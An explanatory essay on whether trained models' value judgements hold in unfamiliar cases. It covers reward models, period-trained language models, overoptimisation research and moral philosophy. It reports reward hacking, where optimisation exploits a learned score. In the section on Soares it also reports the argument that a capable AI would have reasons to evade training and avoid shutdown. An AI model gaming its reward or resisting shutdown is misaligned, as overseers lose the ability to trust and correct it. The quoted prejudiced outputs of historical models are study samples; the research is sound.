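# Whether a Trained Model's Value Judgements Hold Beyond Its Training Data

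## What it means for a model to judge beyond its training data

Language models learn from text that people have written, and most are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers. Companies and researchers now rely on them for value judgements, which are verdicts that something is better, worse, right or wrong, rather than reports of fact. For example, models rank draft answers, grade work and reply to users who ask whether an action would be wrong. Some of these cases resemble nothing in the training data. Researchers disagree about whether the models' judgements remain sound in such cases, and whether they can ever do more than repeat the views of the people who supplied the text and ratings.

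The problem is easy to see with talkie, a language model trained only on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Suppose a user asks talkie whether surgeons may take the heart of a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working, while a machine keeps the heart beating. Surgeons first transplanted a heart from one person to another in 1967, so the training text should contain no discussion of the case. It does contain much about related matters, such as the duties of physicians, the theft of corpses and how doctors recognise death, and the model will produce a verdict from that material.

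That verdict is harder to judge than a forecast. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie described 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels, which anyone can see is wrong. The transplant question has no known answer to check against. Another practical problem is that later text gets past the filters. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced their own model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to late volumes of journals that began before 1913. They add that leaked social values would be harder to detect than leaked facts.

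### Where models evaluate

Trained models make evaluative judgements in three places. One is the reward model, a model that developers train on human comparisons to give each answer a score for how good it is. Annotators read a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer; the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and developers then use its scores to train a language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

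P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 between the scores gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of 105 and 104. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the preferred answer. It is 0.31 when the preferred answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

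A score of 5 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward as representing whatever features the annotators relied on, over the range of cases they saw, and warns against treating it as an absolute measure. The formula also assumes that a single number captures people's preferences and that it doesn't matter who made the comparisons. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer A. All 100 may lean mildly towards A, or 73 may hold firmly to one moral outlook and 27 to another. In both cases, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher than the alternative.

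A model judge, which does similar work in words, is a language model asked to grade or compare answers. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie on the ratings until its average rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They concede that this shaped talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways, so its behaviour now reflects a modern judge's standards as well as the old text it learned from.

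Lastly, a model may judge its own choices, as when a software agent decides whether to carry out a request. *MoralReason* (2025) trained agents for such decisions using 680 morally ambiguous scenarios, to which it added reasoning written in the style of particular ethical theories. An agent can act directly on a mistaken judgement, without a person first comparing two answers.

### Predicting a verdict and making one

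A perfectly accurate reward model would predict which answer people prefer, but that answer might not be better. Early research on machine morality mostly left this possibility aside. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes that work as a prediction problem. Delphi, the largest effort it covers, learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements, most of them by educated crowd workers in the United States, and its success was measured by its agreement with such people.

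A prediction here is a claim about what some group would answer, and it is correct when it matches the group's answer. A judgement of one's own is a claim about what is better or right, and it can be mistaken even when everyone in the group shares it.

People can easily switch between judging a moral question and predicting another's judgement. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 participants to guess how a model would complete moral sentences. About half guessed for talkie and half for GPT-5.5, a current model, and a model judge scored each guess from 0 to 5. On striking or spanking a child who misbehaves, one participant wrote "not a good practice", while talkie's reference answer was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". Under the scoring rules, a guess on the opposite side earns 1 point. The reply was a poor prediction,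 but the score doesn't measure whether the participant was right about spanking, and another participant could have earned full marks with an answer they found repugnant.

Training on human labels rewards a model for the same output whether it is predicting what people prefer or judging what is good. Sparks objects to the method on that ground in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, arguing that satisfying a preference is different from being good, and that whole societies have preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their sex or race. A model that predicted those preferences perfectly would have been wrong about what was good. Sparks also asks for reflective distance, the capacity to step back from one's own motives and ask whether it would be right to act on them. Many everyday human verdicts would probably fail that condition. A weaker condition, which is easier to test,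 is that the model's verdict follows the reasons that make something better, including in cases where the annotators would have been wrong or nobody has answered yet.

How to read a result depends on whether the model is predicting people's judgements or making its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models agree with the overall preferences in the Moral Machine study, which asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, but give nearly deterministic answers where people were divided. That is an error if the model is meant to predict a population's answers, since a 73% majority should come out as 73%, but not necessarily if the model is stating its own verdict. The same issue arises with facts. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans points out that training on text alone teaches a model to imitate text, not to say true things.

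### Three ways in which cases change

A model's training distribution is the range of cases its developers drew training examples from, along with how often each kind of case occurs. A case is out of distribution if it would rarely or never come up in that distribution. The term covers at least three situations, and a model might handle one but fail at another.

A model may face new inputs while the standard for judging them stays the same. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model that picked the better of two English summaries 72.3% of the time. They machine-translated the material into French, Spanish and German, which should not change which summary is better. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts, 65.7% when they translated only the answers and 64.4% when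 they translated both; guessing would give 50%. The reward model was small and is now old, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but they do show that a model can judge worse on new inputs even when the values it should apply have not changed.

The standard may also change while the input stays the same. In 1936 the Gallup poll asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman taking paid work if her husband could support her. A reader today understands the question but is likely to find the disapproving answer wrong. *ProgressGym* uses nine centuries of text and 18 historical language models to turn changes of this kind into tasks, which test whether a method can follow shifting values or anticipate the next shift. However, Luo and colleagues note that a shift in period affects vocabulary, style, social values and knowledge together. When they rewrote everyday scenes from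 a commonsense test in the prose of the 1800s, aiming to keep the difficulty constant, a modern model's accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 54.0%, while their own 1913 model's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. If a model makes a strange moral judgement about an old-fashioned text, the prose alone might therefore be the cause.

In other cases the concept becomes unclear. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that has seen only forks with three to five tines and then meets one with two or six. People might also be unsure whether the object is a fork. The transplant patient raises the same difficulty with more at stake. In nearly every death that writers described before 1931, the heart, breathing and brain failed at almost the same time, so writers had little reason to settle which of the three mattered most. Now a machine keeps the patient's heart and breathing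 going after his brain has stopped. Whether taking his heart would kill him depends on whether he is already dead, and until someone decides that, it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

### Honest or longer

A model's good record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how it will judge unfamiliar ones, as a toy example shows. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons, each between an honest answer and a dishonest one, and always choose the honest answer, which also happens to be longer every time. The rules "prefer the honest answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both score 100% on these data. Neither another thousand comparisons from the same source nor a test on comparisons the developers had held back would distinguish the two rules, because those comparisons come from the same distribution.

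Now take 100 new pairs in which the honest answer is the shorter one. The honesty rule scores 100% and the length rule 0%.

The Bradley–Terry formula also allows a reward model to score both honesty and length. Suppose the model adds *a* points for honesty and *b* points for greater length. The honest answer then leads by *a* + *b* in training, where it is also the longer one, and by *a* − *b* in the new pairs, where it is the shorter one.

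| Points for honesty (*a*) | Points for length (*b*) | Probability for the honest answer, training pairs | Probability for the honest answer, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

All three reward models incur the same penalty in training. Length here is a surface feature, a property that accompanies a value in the data without being part of it, and the labels cannot distinguish the two. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a preference label records which answer won but not which of its qualities made it win. When a value and a surface feature always occur together, what a model learns depends on which rule its design and earlier training make easier to pick up. Real data rarely tie the two so perfectly. If the honest answer were longer in 950 of the 1,000 pairs, the length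 rule would still score 95%, and only the other 50 pairs would provide evidence against it. The Deep Value Benchmark tests language models by tying a value to a surface feature and then separating them.

### The sample and the standpoint

Judging "beyond the training data" has two easily confused meanings. One is judging well on cases unlike the training examples, or detachment from the sample. The other is detachment from the standpoint, which means judging without simply repeating the outlook of the people who produced the training data.

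A model can apply a moral theory to cases beyond its training examples while keeping the standpoint its developers chose. In *MoralReason*, agents were tested on scenarios outside their training distribution. After training, their scores for agreement with the assigned theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism, which looks to the overall balance of good and harm, and by 0.450 for deontology, which looks to duties. Since the score measures agreement with the theory, it would stay high even where the theory gives a bad answer.

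The reverse is also possible. A model trained on the same texts as talkie could consider the question about married women's work, ask whether the same rule would bind husbands, and conclude, against most of the opinion in its sources, that the woman may take the job. It would then have departed from the outlook of its sources, but only on a question they already covered. The same model might judge badly in the case of the transplant patient, or in a familiar dispute presented in an unfamiliar style.

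The real talkie appears to stay close to its sources. Yakura and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5 on 12 moral questions, and the two models gave opposing answers on 10. On marriage between people of different races, talkie's answer was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The researchers chose questions that a reader in 1930 would have understood, so unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But they also chose contested questions, and they had to force GPT-5.5 to pick a side after 94 of 300 trial answers avoided doing so. The result therefore doesn't show how often the two models would disagree on moral questions in general.

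Talkie's standpoint is also not simply that of 1930. A historian's essay, *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, reports asking 100 copies of the model what year it was; the median answer was around 1860. When the historian asked for personal details, the replies mostly described men in the well-off, literate occupations that produced printed English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports something similar in models trained on Polish text from before 1918. A period phrase about "the Jewish question" drew a stock antisemitic figure from one model, while a neutral news opening drew a birth notice from another. These are single samples, so they illustrate more than they measure, but they suggest that an inherited outlook can stay hidden until a prompt raises a relevant subject. Shedding that outlook would not be enough to make a model's judgement impartial, because the model could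 replace its sources' prejudices with others. Impartial judgement does not vary with whose interests or identity are at stake when nothing relevant differs.

Three views differ on how far a model's learned judgement extends. The first is that the soundness of a model's verdicts depends on its training data and declines as cases become less like that data. The second is that human values form a pattern regular enough for a model to learn from examples and extend to cases nobody has labelled. The third is that a model needs the learned pattern but must also reflect on new cases, using its principles and verdicts to correct each other.

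## The view that learned judgement stays tied to its training data

Those who think learned judgement stays tied to its training data can accept that models often judge unfamiliar cases well. They claim that nobody has good reason to expect this, because many different rules fit the training data equally well and the data cannot show which of them will work on such cases.

### Many rules fit the same data

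The rules "prefer the honest answer" and "prefer the longer answer" both fitted the same 1,000 comparisons perfectly. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that every set of observations fits conflicting rules in this way. He invented the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a chosen date, or blue and not examined before it. If the date is the end of this year, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for the first emerald dug up next year.

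Goodman argued that whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" is defined by swapping green and blue in that definition. A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would then need the date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before the date, or if it is bleen and nobody does.

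Goodman's own solution was that people may rely on "green" because they have long used it in predictions, while they have not used "grue" that way. He called this entrenchment, and it is the best reply on behalf of language models. A model trained on human text has learned the categories that people use, so it favours some rules over others and is unlikely to adopt one as contrived as grue.

The reply works less well for values, where the competing rules are often all natural. "A person is dead once the heart has stopped for good" and "a person is dead once the brain has stopped for good" are equally simple, and both fit nearly every death in talkie's sources. If anything, entrenchment favours the heart rule, since doctors had long felt for a pulse, but that habit formed when nobody needed to choose between the two rules. Entrenched categories can also carry old prejudices. Race was a familiar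 category to the writers talkie learned from, and talkie repeated their conclusions about it when asked about interracial marriage. A preference for familiar categories may help a model with new cases while tying it more closely to the standpoint of its sources.

*From Approximation to Emergence* contains a proof closely related to Goodman's riddle. Suppose one kind of case occurs in use but never in training, and two worlds have identical training data but opposite correct answers to that kind of case. A learner that sees only those data will arrive at the same rule in both worlds, so it must be wrong about the new cases in at least one of them. More data of the old kind can't help. However, the proof assumes that nothing connects the right answers in new cases with those in familiar ones, and anyone who thinks that values follow a pattern will reject that assumption.

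### How much a training record can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a good training record guarantees when old and new cases do have something in common. One of their examples is a spam filter that has learned from one group's email and now has to sort a new user's. The result covers any choice between two options, including which of two answers is better. Leaving aside a correction for small samples, it is:

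target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source is the setting the training data came from, and the target is the new setting. The error in each setting is the share of cases the model gets wrong.

The divergence measures how far the two settings differ in ways that could matter to the model. It compares how often two rules that the model could have learned disagree in each setting. If they disagree on 10% of source cases and 30% of target cases, the gap is 0.2. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of rules produces, so it lies between 0 and 2. Researchers can estimate it without knowing the right answer for any target case. Roughly speaking, they train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, and the better it does, the larger the divergence.

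The last term, λ, reflects whether any single rule could serve both settings. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any one rule achieves.

Suppose a reward model errs on 5% of source cases, the divergence is 0.4, and the best shared rule errs on 1% of cases in each setting, so that λ is 0.02. The limit on the target error is then:

0.05 + ½ × 0.4 + 0.02 = 0.27

Wherever the reward model and the best shared rule disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree on at most 6% of source cases. A divergence of 0.4 means that the disagreement rate between any two rules is at most 20 percentage points higher in the target than in the source, so these two disagree on at most 26% of target cases. The shared rule is wrong on 1% of target cases, so the reward model is wrong on at most 27%.

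A large λ is a particular risk for value judgements. Suppose a society reverses its standards on 30% of the questions in a test, while the questions themselves stay the same. Any answer to one of those reversed questions is wrong by either the old standards or the new ones, so every rule's two error rates add up to at least 0.3, and λ is therefore at least 0.3. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, there is no hope of finding a good rule for the target by training only on source data. For cases like the transplant patient, nobody can calculate λ until someone settles what the correct answers are.

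The bound shows that a good training record doesn't guarantee good judgement in a different setting, but it doesn't show that a model will judge worse there. The honesty rule and the length rule give the same result on every training pair and opposite results on every new pair, so the divergence is 2. Neither rule makes an error in training, and λ is 0 because the honesty rule is right in both settings. The limit on the target error is therefore 100% for both rules, although only the length rule fails. Showing that models do judge worse in a different setting requires measurements, such as the drop in accuracy that LeVine and colleagues found after translation.

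Developers can also strengthen the guarantee by broadening the training data. Modern language models learn from such varied text that many apparently new settings resemble something in it. *From Approximation to Emergence* agrees but adds that the makeup of this text is usually unclear, so it is hard to say which settings it covers. A model may do well on a test because its training text contained similar material, yet still fail when a task's goals or hidden assumptions change.

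### Optimising against a learned score

The bound treats the new cases as given, but training with a reward model also produces new cases. As developers train a language model to get higher scores, its answers change, and the reward model must score answers unlike any that annotators compared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences in an experiment that later research has built on. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons, then used the smaller models to choose answers. In one method, best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model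 picks the one it scores highest.

True quality first rose with *n* and then fell, following the formula

R = d(α − βd)

R is the true quality of the chosen answers, with the language model's average answer set at zero. The distance d measures how far selection has shifted the answers from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This is not the divergence used in the bound. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink.

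With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance (d) | True quality (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

Picking the best of about 12 answers gives the highest true quality. With about 1,400 answers, the chosen one is no better than one taken at random, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

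Ordinary noise in the scores would not produce this fall. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points above. Selecting for higher scores would therefore keep raising quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers leaving the reward model's training distribution, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality. This is an interpretation, because they didn't separately measure how unfamiliar the answers were.

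The formula, chosen using values of *n* up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Training once on four times as many comparisons also brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times brought none.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality also rises and then falls under methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training has gone through the data once.

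*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a better estimate of how much extra data helps. It derives a limit on the gain in true quality that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Allowing a larger K therefore brings no benefit once K exceeds log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. The paper's experiments covered that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels. For the smallest reward models, √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable quality, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. Plain log M accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

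Accuracy on a fixed set of familiar comparisons, the usual test for choosing a judge, can be a poor guide to which judge will hold up as the answers change. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained model judges to reproduce a larger judge's preferences between stories, then used them to train story-writing models. Judges that reasoned in words before answering agreed with the larger judge more often on human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the larger judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained with immediate judges. In one experiment, the writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and later fell to 501, while its counterpart peaked at 961. The result is weak evidence about whether reasoning is harmful, because the researchers trained the two kinds of judge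 by different methods, the larger judge also answered immediately, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

Over-optimisation is a good reason not to trust a fixed reward model under unlimited pressure, but it is a weaker argument about learned judgement in general. In the table, the chosen answers remain better than the starting point until *n* reaches about 1,400, so moving away from the data is a net benefit over much of the range. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues also contains evidence of real learning. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared. But the reward models in their tests picked better answers to 128 new prompts, and none of those answers had appeared in the training comparisons, so the models must have carried something over from the old answers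 to the new ones.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the answers change. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on these comparisons makes the gains last longer. This works because people judge the new cases, which then become part of the training data. Defenders of the first view would recommend the same remedy.

### Reckoning and judgement

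Both arguments so far concern how often a model's verdicts are right. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith questioned whether such machines make judgements at all. He distinguished judgement from reckoning, which is calculation in a broad sense, including classification and prediction. Computers can be better at reckoning than people. Judgement is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world their thoughts are about, cares about getting it right and takes responsibility for what they do.

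The distinction matters for unfamiliar cases because a reckoning system works with data recorded in categories that people had already chosen. A system that has learned from hospital records to mark patients as dead or alive could be extremely accurate and still treat the transplant patient as one more record to sort. A doctor at the bedside is trying to understand the patient, not just classify the record, and so can see that the categories themselves are inadequate.

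Sparks is more specific about what makes a judgement moral. An act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't mean "keeps a promise", since people can always ask whether keeping a particular promise is right. The same applies to every other description of an act. A machine that treats each moral question as a question about total welfare would therefore make no moral judgements, even if utilitarianism were true, because it could never ask whether maximising welfare was right. By that standard, the agents in *MoralReason* would not be making moral judgements, however well they applied their assigned theory to new scenarios.

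Sparks doesn't think learning from people solves the problem. A system that predicts human verdicts risks fixing in place the moral views of imperfect people at a particular time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn them by observing behaviour. Sparks objects that such a machine might eventually become certain of what people want, and would then have no way to assess whether it should provide that.

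These arguments concern what it takes to be a judge, but a system could lack those qualities and still give sound verdicts. A pocket calculator has no commitment to arithmetic, yet it correctly adds numbers that nobody has added before. The comparison is generous to models, since engineers know which rule a calculator follows. But it shows that, to support the first view, Smith and Sparks must also claim that only a being with commitments or reflective distance can notice when a familiar rule has stopped working. That claim is plausible for people, but for models it is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by changing the features of a case and checking whether the verdict depends on the relevant ones.

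Smith was also writing about the AI of 2019. Current language models can produce objections to a principle they have just applied, although this may only imitate the reflection Smith had in mind. Sparks sees no reason to think that machines could never be capable of moral judgement.

### Soares on capabilities and alignment

A model might also judge correctly but act on something else. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that a system's capabilities generalise further than its alignment, the match between its aims and those its developers intended. He expects that some AI system's skills will eventually carry over to fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not.

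His reason is that training corrects a system's skills and its goals differently. Many different tasks reinforce accurate reasoning, because mistakes in reasoning get in the way of almost any goal. Nothing comparable moves a system's goals towards the ones people prefer. A capable system would also have reasons to get around some of its training, since it can achieve few of its goals if its operators shut it down.

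Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and they came to do so through hunger and sexual desire. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal. They went on enjoying food and sex, and invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

The analogy implies that a system could understand morality well without being motivated by it. Soares accepts that developers can train models to answer moral questions as well as they answer others, and he considers this weak evidence either way. His argument therefore supports only the part of the first view that concerns conduct, which may stay tied to the conditions of a model's training even if its verdicts remain accurate far beyond them. Accurate verdicts are most of what matters in a model judge, unless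 it has some reason to misreport them, but they may not change what an agent does when it acts on its own decisions.

Evolution is a single, imperfect example. Natural selection works without any foresight of when its methods will fail, whereas developers can test a system and change its training. Soares agrees that this gives developers a better chance, but he doubted that the methods researchers were proposing in 2022 would be enough. He concedes that his view is hard to test in advance, because most of the early warning signs he would expect have already appeared. He could change his mind if researchers understood intelligence better at a technical level, or if systems became much more capable without the break he predicts.

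Beren Millidge has argued the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, but he traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI systems will work and how closely people will supervise them. If he is right about this, Soares's argument applies most strongly to agents that work for long periods on unfamiliar tasks without anyone checking their decisions.

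## The view that values form a pattern a model can learn and extend

A child hears adults call a few dozen acts cruel, such as pulling a cat's tail or mimicking a classmate's stammer, and later recognises cruelty in acts that no adult mentioned. Countless rules fit those examples, which is the problem Goodman described. Yet children who learned from different examples largely agree about which new acts are cruel. Some philosophers infer that cruel acts have something in common that a learner can detect. If so, a network trained on enough human judgements might detect it too.

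### What learning from examples requires

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), developed this inference into an argument about moral words in general. They start from the way moral judgements change in response to facts that anyone could state without moral words. For example, someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. They then learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and judge it right. When they learn that many more people died as a result, they judge it wrong again.

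The argument also relies on supervenience, the principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. In principle, then, someone could describe every possible act completely, without moral words, and mark each description right or wrong. If the descriptions marked "right" had nothing else in common, nobody could learn from the limited number of right acts they encounter how to apply the word to new cases. Since people do learn this, Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the descriptions share a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

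Supervenience alone isn't enough to let a learner extend verdicts to new cases, as a toy example shows. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe each act completely, giving 1,024 possible descriptions, and a coin toss decides the verdict on each. Identical acts still get identical verdicts, so supervenience holds. But a learner who has memorised the verdicts on 100 descriptions can only guess the other 924, and will be right about half the time. Suppose instead that only three of the ten features affect the verdict. A learner who knows that three features matter, but not which three or how, can work out the whole rule from 100 random examples more than 95% of the time.

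The learner in the second case has a head start because it already expects a simple rule. Children presumably have some head start too, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith were writing about people, and their argument does not show that a neural network has the same one. Applied to a network trained on human writing, their argument implies that there is a pattern to find, but not that the network will find it.

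The evidence from children shows only that they learn to use a word as the people around them do. Children in 1930 learned from examples which marriages were "unsuitable" and applied the word to couples they had never met. Their success shows that the prejudice had a pattern, but it is not evidence that the prejudice was sound. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that a model's value judgements can extend beyond its training examples than to the claim that they can be independent of the standpoint those examples reflect.

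### A pattern visible only from inside

John McDowell had already questioned whether someone who doesn't share the values must be able to see the pattern. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he accepted supervenience but argued that there may still be no neutral way to group together exactly the acts that are cruel. Someone who lacked the concept of cruelty could then study a list of cruel acts described in neutral terms, however long, and never learn how to continue it. This idea is usually called shapelessness, a name that Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* traces to the philosopher Simon Blackburn.

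McNaughton and Rawling point out in *Naturalism and Normativity* that every tin opener is a physical object, but physics has no category for tin openers. A hand-held blade and an electric machine are both tin openers because people use them to open tins. Similarly, McDowell could agree with Jackson, Pettit and Smith that cruel acts share something, and answer that they share cruelty, which people learn to see by being brought up to care about it.

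McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, roughly the view that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* explains that non-cognitivists divide a concept like cruelty into a description and an evaluation, and hold that a person could master the description alone. This would be impossible if the concept were shapeless.

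Väyrynen finds the case for shapelessness weak. McDowell claims only that supervenience doesn't rule it out, and Väyrynen knows of no direct argument that it is true. The strongest conclusion he has seen anyone defend is that, for all anyone knows, values are shapeless. He adds that words such as "pain" and "belief" may be shapeless too, in which case shapelessness would reveal nothing special about values. He also distinguishes a claim about what moral words mean from a claim about the acts they apply to. Knowing what "cruel" means may not reveal any neutral pattern in cruel acts, but people could still discover one through moral inquiry.

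None of these philosophers discusses language models here, but shapelessness would affect such models less than one might expect. A system given only neutral records of behaviour, such as who moved where and who cried out, could not learn which acts were cruel. But a language model is trained on text in which people have already described acts as spiteful, tactful or petty, so it learns "cruel" from how people use the word, much as it learns "tin opener".

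McDowell could reply that predicting the words of people who share an outlook isn't the same as sharing it. The difference would matter most in cases nobody has yet described in evaluative terms. If he is right, a model should judge well when a story mentions a "sneer" or a "betrayal" and worse when the same events appear in neutral language. But if a network reliably picked out cruel acts from neutral descriptions of every kind, that would be strong evidence that cruelty has a neutral shape, which McDowell denies. A trained network is a finite rule for turning inputs into outputs. The rule is far too complicated for a person to read, but Väyrynen notes that shapelessness requires more than a neutral pattern too complex for people to express.

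### Reasons that depend on context

Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral judgement needs principles, a position known as particularism. His main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, and a stronger one when the mood is too sombre, but may be no reason if the remark is also offensive. Philosophers call this dependence on context "holism about reasons".

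Dancy replies to Jackson, Pettit and Smith that learners come to know what sorts of difference a feature can make, and don't need to find a feature common to all right acts. This knowledge guides them in new cases without fixing the answer in advance. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to notice what matters when it matters. This names the ability without explaining it, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith had asked how people acquire it.

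Holism is also compatible with a pattern. For example, one rule might be that humour counts in favour of a remark if the audience will enjoy it and it isn't offensive. The effect of humour changes with context, as Dancy requires, but the rule involves only three features, and a learner could master it from a few examples. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that morality must have this kind of structure if wise people can judge a full range of new cases reliably. On their account, a finite number of considerations serve as reasons, and a finite number of others strengthen or cancel them in regular ways.

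Tsu, in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed*, objects that the number of morally relevant features may be unlimited. Wearing yellow shoelaces normally doesn't matter morally, but it does if someone has promised their girlfriend that they will wear them on a date. This example is less troublesome than Tsu suggests, because the familiar idea of a promise explains why the shoelaces matter. A network that had learned about promises wouldn't need training data about shoelaces. The case of the transplant patient is harder, because familiar ideas about killing and about corpses both seem to apply to him.

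Other critics question how reliable wise people are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers regard moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. They were describing people, but the description plausibly fits a trained network too. It would explain why a network performs well on many unlabelled cases, without implying that it would perform well on cases unlike any it was trained on.

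### Moral prototypes

In "The Neural Representation of the Social World" (1996) and other works, Paul Churchland proposed that a person's moral knowledge consists of prototypes, typical examples that the brain extracts from experience. He used small artificial neural networks, including one trained to recognise faces, to show how a brain might do this without storing any rules.

When a network processes a case, each of its internal units becomes active to some degree. These activity levels are the case's coordinates in a space with one dimension per unit. Training adjusts the connections between units until cases of the same kind lie close together in that space. The centre of each cluster acts as a prototype, and the network classifies a new case by its nearest prototype.

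Suppose a network represents pranks by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for harm and one for playfulness. Its prototype of cruelty is at (0.8, 0.2) and its prototype of friendly teasing is at (0.2, 0.8). A new prank at (0.5, 0.7) is 0.58 from cruelty and 0.32 from teasing, so the network classifies it as teasing. A prank at (0.9, 0.9), which is both very harmful and very playful, is 0.71 from each. The network's examples give it no basis for choosing between them, but a small change in either number would lead it to give a confident-looking answer.

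Churchland explained many moral disputes as disagreements about which prototype fits. People who disagree about abortion may agree on most facts about an early fetus, but one side classifies it with persons and the other with growths of tissue. The transplant patient resembles both a living patient and a corpse. Prototypes explain why the case is hard, but distance from each prototype doesn't by itself determine which resemblance should count.

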